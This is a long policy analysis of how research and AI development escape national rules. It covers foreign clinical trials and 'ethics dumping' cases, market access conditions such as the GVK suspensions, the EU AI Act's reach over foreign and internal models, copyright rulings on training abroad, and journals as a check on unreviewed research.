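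The overall American share is much the same as in an earlier five-year period, when 102,596 of 292,766 participants were in the United States, according to CenterWatch's *Two-Thirds of Trial Subjects for Drug Approvals Are Outside the US*. But it varies a lot between years and drugs. *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs* found a median American share of 33% for drugs approved in 2017, 47% in 2020 and 25% in 2023.

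The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) found that 80% of the applications the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008 already contained foreign data. The FDA had inspected 0.7% of the foreign trial sites behind those applications and 1.9% of the American ones. The auditors also warned that the FDA might not know about some early trials abroad, because companies were increasingly running them without an investigational new drug application (IND).

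Foreign sites are not necessarily poorly regulated. In the five-year figures, the countries with the most participants after the United States were Poland, Germany and Russia, with about 4% each, followed by Japan, Canada and the Czech Republic. Cancer trials have since shifted towards Asia. *Race and trial region changes in cancer clinical trials* reports that Asia's share of participants in trials supporting FDA approvals rose from 7.4% in 2013–2016 to 19.7% in 2021–2024. Europe's share fell by about eight percentage points, which accounts for most of Asia's gain, and North America's fell by less than three.

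Most poor countries host few clinical trials. Lou and colleagues examined 62,654 randomised trials with 36.8 million participants and found that richer countries' share of participants far exceeded their share of the world's disease. African countries bear 65% of the global burden of HIV/AIDS, yet richer countries supplied 58% of participants in HIV/AIDS trials. WHO (2026) counted 822 new trials in its Africa region in 2025, against 31,097 in the Western Pacific, which includes China and Japan. A rule that discouraged all trials in poor countries would make this imbalance worse.

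### What counts as ethics dumping

The European Commission coined the term "ethics dumping" in 2013, according to The New Economy's *Medical research is conducted in developing countries to avoid ethics legislation*. The Commission was worried that European organisations would do ethically sensitive research outside the EU in ways that would be unacceptable in Europe. The word "dumping" comes from trade, where it means exporting goods at unfairly low prices.

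In the case-study collection *Ethics Dumping*, Schroeder, Cook and colleagues (2018) use the title term for two kinds of conduct. Some researchers deliberately go abroad to do what their own country prohibits. Others exploit people because the researchers know too little about ethics or local conditions, or because the host country has little capacity to review research. In one case, a genetic study of the San people of southern Africa included a published supplement with conclusions that the San found insulting. In another, an aid organisation that did research in an African village publicly reported illegal genital cutting, which left the community feeling betrayed.

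The second problem requires better knowledge, which researchers can gain by, for instance, consulting the community before the study starts. Tougher penalties would do more to address the first. Local ethics committees can help with both, but Schroeder and colleagues say a committee needs expertise, independence and some way to make researchers comply. African committees often lack money and face pressure from researchers and sponsors.

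### Pfizer's meningitis trial in Kano

In 1996 a meningitis epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in Nigeria. The American company Pfizer sent a team to a hospital in the northern city of Kano to test whether Trovan, an antibiotic it was developing, could treat children with the disease. The team enrolled 200 children and gave half of them Trovan and the other half ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic. Five children died on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone. Others suffered deafness, paralysis or brain damage.

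Meningitis itself causes all of these harms, so the figures don't show that Trovan was the worse drug. The families complained mainly about consent. They said Pfizer had not told them that the treatment was experimental, or that Médecins Sans Frontières was offering a proven one for free at the same hospital. They also alleged that Pfizer gave the comparison group too little ceftriaxone, which would have made Trovan look better. Pfizer replied that the dose was adequate, that parents had consented orally and that the Nigerian government knew about the trial.

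Pfizer had a letter of ethics approval from the hospital, dated before the trial began. The Washington Post, which exposed the trial in December 2000, later reported that the lead Nigerian doctor admitted his office had written the letter afterwards. The hospital had no ethics committee at the time. As in He Jiankui's case, nobody had checked the paperwork before the research went ahead.

Families sued Pfizer in New York in 2001 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring claims in American courts for violations of international law. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2009, holding that international law forbids medical experiments on people without their consent. That July, Pfizer settled a separate suit by the state of Kano for $75 million, including up to $35 million for participants and their families. The first four families received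 $175,000 each in 2011, fifteen years after the clinical trial, and Pfizer settled the American cases the same year without admitting wrongdoing.

The litigation showed that courts in a sponsor's home country can hear claims about a clinical trial conducted abroad. But in 2013 the US Supreme Court restricted the statute to claims with a strong connection to the United States, which made this route much harder for later plaintiffs.

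### HIV drugs in pregnancy

Some HIV drug trials in the 1990s were disputed even though researchers ran them openly. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT cut mother-to-child transmission from about 25% to 8%. Women took AZT for weeks during pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour, and their babies then took it for six weeks. The treatment cost about $800 per pregnancy, far beyond most African health budgets. That June, experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended testing shorter, cheaper courses against a placebo.

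Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, criticized these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They counted 16 trials in developing countries, 15 of which left some women without any effective drug. The US government funded nine of those 15. In the two comparable American trials, every woman could get AZT or a similar drug. Lurie and Wolfe argued that researchers owed all participants the best proven treatment and could have compared the short course with the full one, as a Harvard group was doing in Thailand. They warned that if a country's poverty could justify a placebo, sponsors could exploit poor people almost anywhere.

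Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led NIH and the CDC, replied that health ministries needed to know whether the short course was better than no treatment, which was what their patients were getting. If the short course proved worse than the full course, a trial without a placebo group might not show whether it was better than no treatment, because transmission rates differ with breastfeeding and the mother's health. Edward Mbidde, who chaired a Ugandan AIDS research committee, objected to the idea that Americans were imposing the trials. He said that Ugandans were studying their own people for their own people's good.

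A trial of about 400 women in Bangkok showed in February 1998 that a few weeks of AZT reduced mother-to-child transmission of HIV from 18.9% with a placebo to 9.4%. Sponsors of similar trials then stopped using placebos, and poorer countries had a treatment they had some hope of affording. The result also implies that about 19 babies in the placebo group who acquired HIV would have escaped it if their mothers had taken the short course.

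These trials count as "ethics dumping" only if participants are owed the best care available anywhere. If the women were owed only the care they could otherwise expect, the researchers took nothing away from them. But this second standard is dangerous when a sponsor will sell its drug mainly in rich countries, because the participants would bear the risk for other people's benefit.

### Cervical screening in India

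People made the same argument about three trials that began in India between 1998 and 2000. The trials tested cheap ways to screen for cervical cancer, chiefly visual inspection, in which a health worker applies vinegar (acetic acid) to the cervix and looks for abnormal patches. Rich countries mostly used the Pap smear, which needs a laboratory and trained staff. Researchers assigned whole slums or villages to screening or no screening. Of about 374,000 women, 141,000 were in the unscreened groups, which received health education and information about where to get screened.

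| Trial and main funder | Screening tested | Deaths from cervical cancer among unscreened women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai, NIH | Visual inspection, four rounds | 98 by 2011 | 31% lower mortality |
| Osmanabad, Gates Foundation | One round of visual inspection, Pap smear or a test for human papillomavirus (HPV) | 64 by 2007 | Only the HPV test reduced mortality |
| Dindigul, Gates Foundation | One round of visual inspection | 92 by 2006 | Lower incidence and mortality |

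In their chapter of *Ethics Dumping*, Sandhya Srinivasan, Veena Johari and Amar Jesani argue that the unscreened women should have had Pap smears, which major Indian hospitals had offered since the 1970s. They say neither the United States nor France, home of the collaborating cancer agency, would have approved the trial's design. The investigators answered that India had no organised screening programme and could not base one on the Pap smear.

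Screening would not have prevented all 254 deaths among unscreened women. Another 294 women died in the screened groups, which were larger. If visual inspection had lowered mortality by 31% among Mumbai's unscreened women, it would have prevented about 30 of the 98 deaths there. A single Pap smear did not measurably reduce deaths in Osmanabad, although regular smears do in rich countries. The critics have a stronger case on consent. The English consent form in Mumbai explained cervical cancer and where to get tested, but the version in Marathi, the local language, left this out.

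That omission came to light after an American doctor complained to the US government in 2011. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research on people that the US health department funds, also found that the Mumbai hospital's ethics committee had made decisions without a quorum. It did not find the unscreened group unethical, and it could not investigate the Osmanabad trial because its funding was private. India's drug regulator had no role, since none of the trials tested a drug.

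Lie (2018) defends the trials in *Misguided and controversial recommendations on "ethics dumping"*. He points out that experts still doubted in the early 2000s whether visual inspection would work as a screening programme, and that some international guidelines allow exceptions to the rule on proven treatment when research serves local needs. He also objects to the word "dumping", which suggests that rich countries export a burden for their own benefit, when this research was meant to help Indian women. The objection is good, but it does not excuse the defective consent form.

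### A herpes vaccine on St Kitts

William Halford's 2016 trial on the Caribbean island of St Kitts is much closer to pure jurisdictional arbitrage. Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, had developed a vaccine from live, weakened herpes virus and co-founded a company, Rational Vaccines, to sell it. He injected the vaccine into 20 people who already had herpes, most of them Americans who travelled to the island for the trial. No IRB had approved the plan, and the FDA had received no application. The government of St Kitts and Nevis said nobody had told it about the trial.

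The company probably went to the island largely to avoid review, since herpes is common in the United States and it could have found patients there. Some participants later reported side effects, but the trial had no independent monitoring or comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the vaccine caused them or whether it had any benefit.

Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, revealed the trial in August 2017, two months after Halford had died of cancer. It also reported that he had injected people in hotel rooms in Illinois in 2013, where American rules applied, so he had concealed his work before he moved it abroad. The university first said that it had no responsibility for the trial, then acknowledged serious violations of rules and of its own policies. It had promised the government to protect human subjects in its employees' research, which gave it authority over Halford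 wherever he worked, but it could not use that authority because it did not know about the trial.

### The TRUST code

The EU-funded project behind *Ethics Dumping* also wrote a code of conduct for research in poor settings, known since 2023 as the TRUST Code. Its four values are fairness, respect, care and honesty. Under the code, research that a rich country would prohibit should not take place in a poorer one, with possible exceptions for local conditions such as a disease that rich countries rarely see. Researchers who rely on an exception must justify it publicly.

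The European Commission made the code a mandatory reference document for its Horizon 2020 research programme in August 2018. TRUST (2018) lists 21 main adopters, including the University of Cape Town, the Polish National Science Centre, the journal publisher Nature Portfolio and, most recently, the nutrition network ENN in June 2025. The number of adopters measures endorsement more than effect. A better test of effect would be how many projects funders changed or refused because of the code, and whether participants complained less often.

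Lie worries that funders will treat one side of the standard-of-care dispute as settled and reject useful research on diseases of poverty. The exception for local conditions should reduce that risk, though much depends on how funders interpret it. Like other funding conditions, the code only affects researchers who need the money. It could influence publicly funded work like the AZT trials, but neither Pfizer nor Rational Vaccines needed a grant from the Commission.

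Host countries also have their own reasons to want foreign trials. *Globalization in clinical drug development for sickle cell disease* mentions research capacity, experience and access to new medicines, which matter a great deal for a disease most common in the global South. Local review is also not always less competent. A hospital ethics committee in Mumbai called the unscreened group unethical, which the American office did not, but the committee lacked the power to stop the trial, and it continued.

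### Competition for early-phase trials

Rich and middle-income countries now compete openly to host Phase 1 trials, and Australia has been particularly successful. For most early trials there, an ethics committee reviews the plan and the sponsor only notifies the national regulator. DCRI (2026), the Duke institute's brief on a policy meeting, says that trials can start less than 70 days after the sponsor finalizes the protocol. It also credits Australia with a generous tax incentive and a "remarkable safety record". According to IFP, a Washington think tank, North American biotech companies sponsor 42% of Phase 1 cancer trials in Australia.

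China has two routes for approving trials. Companies can apply to the national regulator, which in 2025 proposed halving its review period from 60 days to 30, according to PharmaVoice. Researchers at major hospitals can instead run "investigator-initiated" trials, which need only an ethics committee's approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *‘A concerted industry-government effort’*. These hospital-run trials let companies drop bad candidates early and cheaply. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), the US government's plan to win back early trials, acknowledges that they involve trade-offs in oversight and quality control. The gene-editing treatment that preceded a child's death in Shanghai in 2025 also had a hospital's approval.

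American officials say the United States is falling behind, but counts of Phase 1 trials conflict. HHS says China's share of these trials passed the American share in 2021. BioCentury's *U.S. still top spot for Phase I trials* (2026) found that the United States still hosted the most trials started between 2021 and 2025. It used ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry that probably misses many Chinese trials, which may explain much of the difference.

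Much of the American delay occurs outside the FDA's formal review. The FDA's 30-day limit is competitive with other countries' limits, and Clinical Leader (2026) argues that sponsors are rarely waiting for it. According to HHS, companies take an average of 380 days from first requesting an FDA consultation to submitting an IND, partly because they do more tests than they need. Ethics review and contract negotiations can then take up to another 13 months. A country can cut much of this time without accepting more risk to participants, by standardising contracts or stating clearly which tests it requires.

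HHS launched its plan in June 2026. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the existing system "drives too much clinical research overseas", according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. The plan reduces animal testing in some cases and requires less manufacturing data before Phase 1. HHS also promises "significant" reform of IRBs and expects the clearer requirements to save companies 6 to 12 months. Congress is working on complementary measures, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026).

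A government is changing its rules because research is leaving, which is fairly direct evidence for the half of the race-to-the-bottom argument that the pollution studies left open. It is less certain whether the changes also weaken the rules, since some of the tests the government wants to drop may protect nobody. The FDA also argues that it is less able to oversee safety when trials move overseas, so a faster process at home could bring more participants under its supervision.

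The most unusual part of the plan is a pilot in which outside institutions, including hospitals, contract research companies and regulatory advisers, will help sponsors prepare their applications and also review them. FDA staff will examine the material as it arrives. BioCentury reports that the agency intends to choose the outside reviewers by the end of 2026 and accept applications in 2027. RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot* reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said there is significant public interest in the pilot. Reviewers who help prepare an application have a reason to judge it favorably, and contract research companies also get their income from sponsors. The pilot's safety will therefore depend heavily on how closely the FDA checks the reviewers' work.

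## Market access rules for products and AI models developed abroad

A company that tests a drug abroad usually still hopes to sell it in the United States or Europe. Regulators there can't stop the trial, but they can refuse the drug unless the trial met their standards. A rule like this, which lets a company sell a product in a country only if it developed the product in a certain way, is a market access condition. The company can still work wherever it likes, but it may lose the market if its work falls below the standard. The condition therefore raises L, the term that includes lost sales in the inequality for moving research.

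The regulator usually acts after the work is over. Refusing a drug does not help people the trial has already harmed, so the condition protects participants only if the sponsor foresees a refusal and runs the trial more carefully.

### How regulators check foreign drug trials

In the US, 21 CFR 312.120 sets the conditions for accepting foreign trials that a sponsor ran without an investigational new drug application (IND). Until October 27, 2008, the FDA generally accepted such trials if qualified investigators had run them well and followed "ethical principles acceptable to the world community" (Federal Register, 2008). It has since required good clinical practice instead, which includes approval by an independent ethics committee and informed consent (FDA, 2012).

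The FDA must also be able to check the data through an on-site inspection if it considers one necessary (rule text reproduced in LegalFix's *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND*). A trial that fails these conditions cannot support an application, but the FDA will still examine its data, which makes sense because even a badly run trial may reveal a dangerous side effect. Under *21 C.F.R. § 314.106*, a company that relies entirely on foreign trials must also show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice, and that the investigators were of recognised competence.

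William Halford ran a herpes vaccine trial on St Kitts without ethics committee approval, even though this meant his company could not have used it to support an American application. The prospect of being refused market access most effectively deters companies that plan far enough ahead to worry about approval.

The EU has a similar condition. If a company applies to run a trial in the EU and relies on data from an earlier trial elsewhere, the Clinical Trials Regulation requires the earlier trial to have followed principles equivalent to the EU's own on participants' rights and safety and the reliability of the data. The EU's rules on approving medicines for sale contain much the same test. Because the principles only have to be equivalent, a host country can organise ethics review in its own way, provided the protection is as good.

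Inspectors visit only a tiny fraction of foreign trial sites, as the FDA's record in 2008 showed. But a sponsor can lose the whole product if an inspection goes badly, so it has more reason to take that small risk seriously than if the worst outcome were a modest fine.

### The GVK Biosciences suspensions

In 2014 a single inspection of GVK Biosciences, a contract research company in Hyderabad, India, put hundreds of medicines at risk. The company ran studies for makers of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. A generic manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the original trials and usually needs only a small study showing that its copy delivers the same amount of the drug into the blood at about the same rate.

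Inspectors from the French medicines agency alleged that ten GVK employees had falsified electrocardiograms in nine trials between 2008 and 2013, according to BioCentury's *EMA recommends suspending drugs tested by Indian CRO* (2015). Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg suspended 25 generics, according to GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio* (2015). The European Commission had meanwhile asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to review all medicines that relied on trials at GVK's site.

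*GVK Biosciences*, the European Medicines Agency's summary of the case, describes a review of more than 1,000 products. About 300 stayed on the market because their makers had enough data from other sources, and the agency recommended suspending about 700. These figures count each form and strength separately, so two strengths of the same tablet count as two products, and the review covered only about 50 active ingredients. Companies asked the agency to re-examine seven medicines and succeeded with one. On July 16, 2015, the Commission made the decision binding on every member state.

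The EMA found no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective. GVK called the action "unprecedented and highly disproportional", according to PharmTech's *EMA Recommends Suspension of 700 Drugs Tested at GVK Site* (2015). The objection has some merit, since inspectors had alleged falsification in only nine trials. But the agency concluded that it could not trust the site's other data, because the manipulation was systematic, had lasted at least five years and had involved many staff. Regulators could not easily repeat every study, so they required the companies to supply other evidence for their medicines.

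GVK's customers lost market access for their products, although French inspectors had accused only GVK's staff. This gives every drug company a reason to audit the contractors it hires abroad, even if it may seem unfair to the customers. Regulators rarely have the staff to do these audits themselves.

National authorities could exempt a medicine from the suspensions if patients had no adequate alternative, and its maker then had 12 months to supply new data. Regulators can more easily refuse a product when patients can switch to another. They also suspended these medicines because the data were unreliable, not because volunteers had been mistreated. A regulator would probably find it harder to reject an effective new drug whose trial was unethical but accurate, because future patients would then go without it over a wrong done to past ones.

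### Cosmetics tested on animals

The EU's ban on animal-tested cosmetics is based on the ethics of the testing, regardless of the quality of the data. Companies may not sell a cosmetic in the EU if they tested its ingredients on animals to meet EU safety requirements. Three members of a European trade association had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU to sell cosmetics in China and Japan. The association asked a British court whether those companies would commit an offence by selling products with the same ingredients in Britain, which was then in the EU.

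The British court referred the question to the EU's highest court, which ruled in September 2016. Member states may prohibit the sale of a cosmetic if the company uses results from animal tests to prove to European regulators that it is safe, regardless of where the tests took place or whether foreign law required them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products*, 2016). The court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid the ban by moving their animal tests abroad.

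Citeline's *Landmark EU Ruling* points out that animal testing for another country does not in itself violate the EU ban. A company can therefore sell in both China and the EU if it has other evidence of safety for European regulators. The ban makes animal tests useless for selling in Europe, but a company may still have to do them to sell in China.

### When a market gives a regulator leverage

A market access condition is strong only when the market is large and the developer needs to sell there. The regulator must also be able to trace how the developer made the product, and be willing to refuse it even when its own citizens lose something. Generic drugs met all of these conditions in 2015, but the other kinds of biological research meet them much less well.

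| Condition | Generic drugs tested abroad | Embryos edited abroad | Pathogen experiments abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | The whole EU | Few patients so far | Often no product to sell |
| Need to sell there | Yes | No, because parents can travel | Usually no |
| Traceable history | Trial records and inspections | Records held by a foreign clinic | Mainly what the researchers publish |
| Willingness to refuse | Yes, except for critical medicines | No country will refuse a baby | Usually nothing to refuse |

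The best-known account of how far market power can spread rules is the "Brussels effect", which Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules for what it sells there. If making a separate version for everyone else costs more than it saves, the company follows the European rules worldwide, without any other government having to agree.

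Bradford thinks companies follow EU rules worldwide when the EU has a large market, the expertise to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than other places. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to vary their products or production by country. Other governments sometimes copy the rules later, often because companies that already follow them want their competitors at home to do the same.

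Critics doubt that the last condition holds as often as the theory requires. Apple changed its chargers worldwide after an EU rule, but when another EU law forced it to allow rival app stores on iPhones in 2024, it at first allowed them only in the EU. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, predicted in 2022 that the EU's AI law would have a limited Brussels effect. He expected large online platforms and AI built into internationally traded goods to follow European rules fairly widely, but thought companies could adapt software made for local customers to local law.

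Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a second one just for Europe, though it can cheaply give Europeans different filters or a later launch date. A European rule on training could therefore affect the model that everyone else uses. The developer can also decline to sell the model in Europe, and is more likely to do so the more the rule costs to follow.

### What the EU AI Act requires of foreign developers

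The EU AI Act, which passed in 2024, applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Offering access over the internet counts as placing a model on the market, so a company can't avoid the law by keeping the model on American servers. A provider outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it.

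| General-purpose model on the EU market | Provider's main duties |
|---|---|
| Any, with exemptions for some open-source models | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data |
| One with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training | Also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering |

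These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission's AI Office could only deal with companies informally. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories of a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines.

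The Commission can now demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU, which is the closest equivalent to what happened to GVK's customers.

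A drug company must wait for approval before it sells a medicine, whereas an AI developer can release a model without a licence and the Commission may step in afterwards. This is weak protection against harm that happens quickly, and against models that people can download, because an order to withdraw a model would not delete the copies already made.

Tracing how a developer made a model is also difficult. French inspectors could compare the heart recordings in Hyderabad with one another. The Commission can test a finished model's behavior, but such tests reveal little about whether the developer took proper care during training. To judge that, it needs training logs, internal test results and staff who will answer questions, most of them outside Europe. It can fine a provider that withholds information or supplies false information, but it may not know what to ask for.

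The EU is a large market and most leading developers want to sell there, so it meets two of the conditions for leverage fairly well. Whether it would be willing to refuse a model is harder to judge. Lawfare argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will shape whether providers take the code seriously. If a model were withdrawn, European businesses that had built products on it would be among the first to suffer. As with medicines, refusal would be easier if several comparable models were available.

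### Copyright claims over training abroad

Courts have begun to decide whether someone in one country can object to training that took place in another. So far the cases concern copyright rather than safety, but developers will raise the same arguments about territory against any rule on training.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's pictures from the internet to train Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images. Stability is a British company, but Getty had to drop its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, according to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025).

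Getty then relied on Britain's ban on the commercial import of an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. Its lawyer stressed that companies could otherwise do the copying abroad and bring the benefits into Britain.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be purely electronic, but held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy. Training had adjusted the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does, but the weights had never stored Getty's pictures. She therefore rejected the argument about circumvention. The EU's highest court had accepted a similar argument about cosmetics, but under a law that made market access depend on how companies had tested their products, whereas the British statute applied only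 to copies.

The judge also considered what would follow if she was wrong about the weights. People in Britain had downloaded some versions of the model, perhaps millions of times, and she found that each download would count as an import. But Stability's own online service sent users only the finished images and kept the model on servers abroad, which could not be an import on any reading of the statute. Most leading AI companies sell access in this way, so a law that covers only imports would not apply to most of what they do.

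The judge allowed Getty to appeal because the point was "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. Even a win for Getty might change little in practice. Taylor Wessing (2026) presumes that the online version would still not infringe, which would give Stability a way around the ruling.

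On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers, against the American music generator Suno. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes it as the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. The court found that Suno's models had memorised songs such as "Daddy Cool" and could reproduce them from simple prompts. It also analysed American fair use law itself, decided that it did not excuse the training, and ordered Suno to stop copying the songs in the United States to train its models.

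*Throwing comity to the wind* (2026), a commentary on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, criticises the court for reaching beyond Germany's borders. "Comity" is the respect that courts customarily show for other countries' laws and courts. The criticism is strongest for the order about copying in the United States, because Suno's home courts are already hearing cases on similar questions and may not enforce a German order. But the Munich court also prohibited Suno from offering the model in Germany if the company had trained it on the songs. German courts can enforce that ban much more easily, and it works like a market access condition.

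The ruling has a narrow basis, because the court claimed authority over the American training under a German law that gives special rights to collecting societies. Publishers and record labels could not use that law. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the judgment is also not final.

The EU AI Act avoids some of this uncertainty. Its preamble states that the duty to have a copyright policy applies to every provider on the EU market, wherever the training took place. A safety rule could likewise require a developer to show how it trained a model before Europeans could use the model. Courts would then not have to decide whether the training was illegal where it happened.

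### Models that stay inside the company

All of these rules depend on a product reaching the market. A developer can instead keep a model inside the company, where only its own staff and software use it.

Keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it can do damage through the company's own computers. It can also be very valuable without being sold, for instance by writing the company's software or speeding up its research. A company that uses a model this way gives up some sales but avoids the duties that come with release. Stricter rules on release might therefore encourage some companies to keep their most capable models internal.

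EU law mostly doesn't cover models that a company trains abroad and uses only internally. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act therefore almost certainly doesn't cover a model that a company trains in California and uses there only for its own research.

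Other cases are less clear. If an internal model generates the training data for a model that the company sells, a regulator could argue that the internal model was essential to the product. The company could reply that it sold only the second model. An internal model might also be covered if employees in the EU use it, because the law applies to some AI systems that a company puts into service there for its own use. However, most of the strict duties for such systems apply only to sensitive purposes such as hiring.

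The law sometimes applies before release if the developer intends to release the model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after learning that it will. The provider must also assess serious risks that arise during development. But a company that does not plan to release a model in Europe can argue that it is not the provider of a model on the EU market.

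European lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring any developer that sells a model in the EU to report on all its models above a certain size, including those it keeps internal. US policy similarly makes universities with federal funding disclose risky pathogen research they do with other money. The technical documentation for models on sale might help enforce the EU requirement, since providers must already describe where their training data came from, and that should include data generated by an internal model.

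Such a condition would affect most of today's leading developers, because they sell to European customers. It would require them to reveal their most closely guarded work to a foreign regulator, and their home governments might object on national security grounds. It would not affect a government laboratory, or a company that earned enough from using its models internally to do without selling AI in Europe.

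## Journals and conferences as a check on unreviewed research

Much pathogen research never leads to a product, so market access conditions don't apply to it. But the researchers usually want to publish, because publications help them get jobs and grants. Leading journals receive papers from all over the world and can apply the same rules to all of them. An editor in London can refuse a paper from Shenzhen without any authority over the laboratory there. A researcher who avoids review may therefore lose the chance to publish, as well as grants and sales.

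### What medical editors require

The most widely used rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*. ICMJE's *Protection of Research Participants* tells authors to seek approval from an independent review body and to be ready to show editors proof of it. If there is doubt about whether a study met the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's ethical principles for research on people, the authors must show that the review body explicitly approved the doubtful part. Editors may still judge for themselves, so a sponsor that finds a lenient committee abroad can't count on its approval to satisfy a journal.

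ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* adds that editors should consider a trial only if it was in a public registry by the time the first patient consented. This makes it harder to hide a trial that goes badly. When the rule took effect in 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, rose from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October. That is probably the best evidence that editors can change what researchers do in many countries at once. But registering a trial takes little effort and an editor can check it in minutes, while the other requirements are harder to verify.

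| Requirement | What an editor can check | What can escape the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | The approval letter, its date, and the committee's reply if the editor writes to it | A forged letter that nobody follows up, or a committee that approves almost anything |
| Informed consent | A blank consent form and the authors' statement | What the researchers actually told participants |
| Trial registration | The public entry and its date | A trial that the authors leave out of the paper |

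An editor who suspects a breach normally asks the authors to explain. The editor can then reject the manuscript or, if the journal has already published it, retract it or attach a public warning called an expression of concern. The editor can also tell the authors' university or funder, which can examine records, stop a project or dismiss someone.

Rejection alone is a weak check, because authors can submit to another journal. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) tells editors to keep submissions confidential, including whether they received them, so the next editor may never learn of the first editor's doubts. "Predatory" journals accept almost anything for a fee. Many journals outside the committee follow its recommendations voluntarily, but it has no authority to enforce them.

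These expectations are also fairly recent. *Institutional review board approval and publication of human research results* examined 102 biomedical journals on a 1995 list and found that about half published no requirement for IRB approval. Of the 48 that clearly required it, 37 relied on a statement in the manuscript and only seven asked for a separate signed statement.

### The H5N1 papers

In late 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were considering papers by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, respectively, on bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked its biosecurity advisory board to review both. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never before asked journals to withhold results.

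The request did not bind the journals. Their editors were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to do so. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board reversed its position and voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had by then made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the board's meeting to favour publication.

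The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool in export controls, which are licensing rules on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. EU controls cover knowledge about making certain dangerous pathogens, and Dutch officials decided that Fouchier would be exporting such knowledge if he sent his revised manuscript to *Science* in Washington. He argued that the rules exempted basic research and at first said he would send the manuscript without a licence. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

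*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute had delayed both papers by some months, but they included the methods as well as the results. A refused licence might have kept the methods out of print, but the virus would still have been stored in Rotterdam, and Fouchier had already described his main finding at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The dispute probably affected later experiments more, since it led to the researchers' year-long moratorium and to closer American review.

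### Gene-editing work that editors did not see in time

He Jiankui wrote a scientific paper on the birth of the gene-edited twins and reportedly submitted it to *Nature* and then to *JAMA*. Neither published it. Journals keep submissions confidential, so it is hard to tell how much the editors objected to the ethics and how much to the science. The twins had already been born by then, and He Jiankui announced their birth in YouTube videos.

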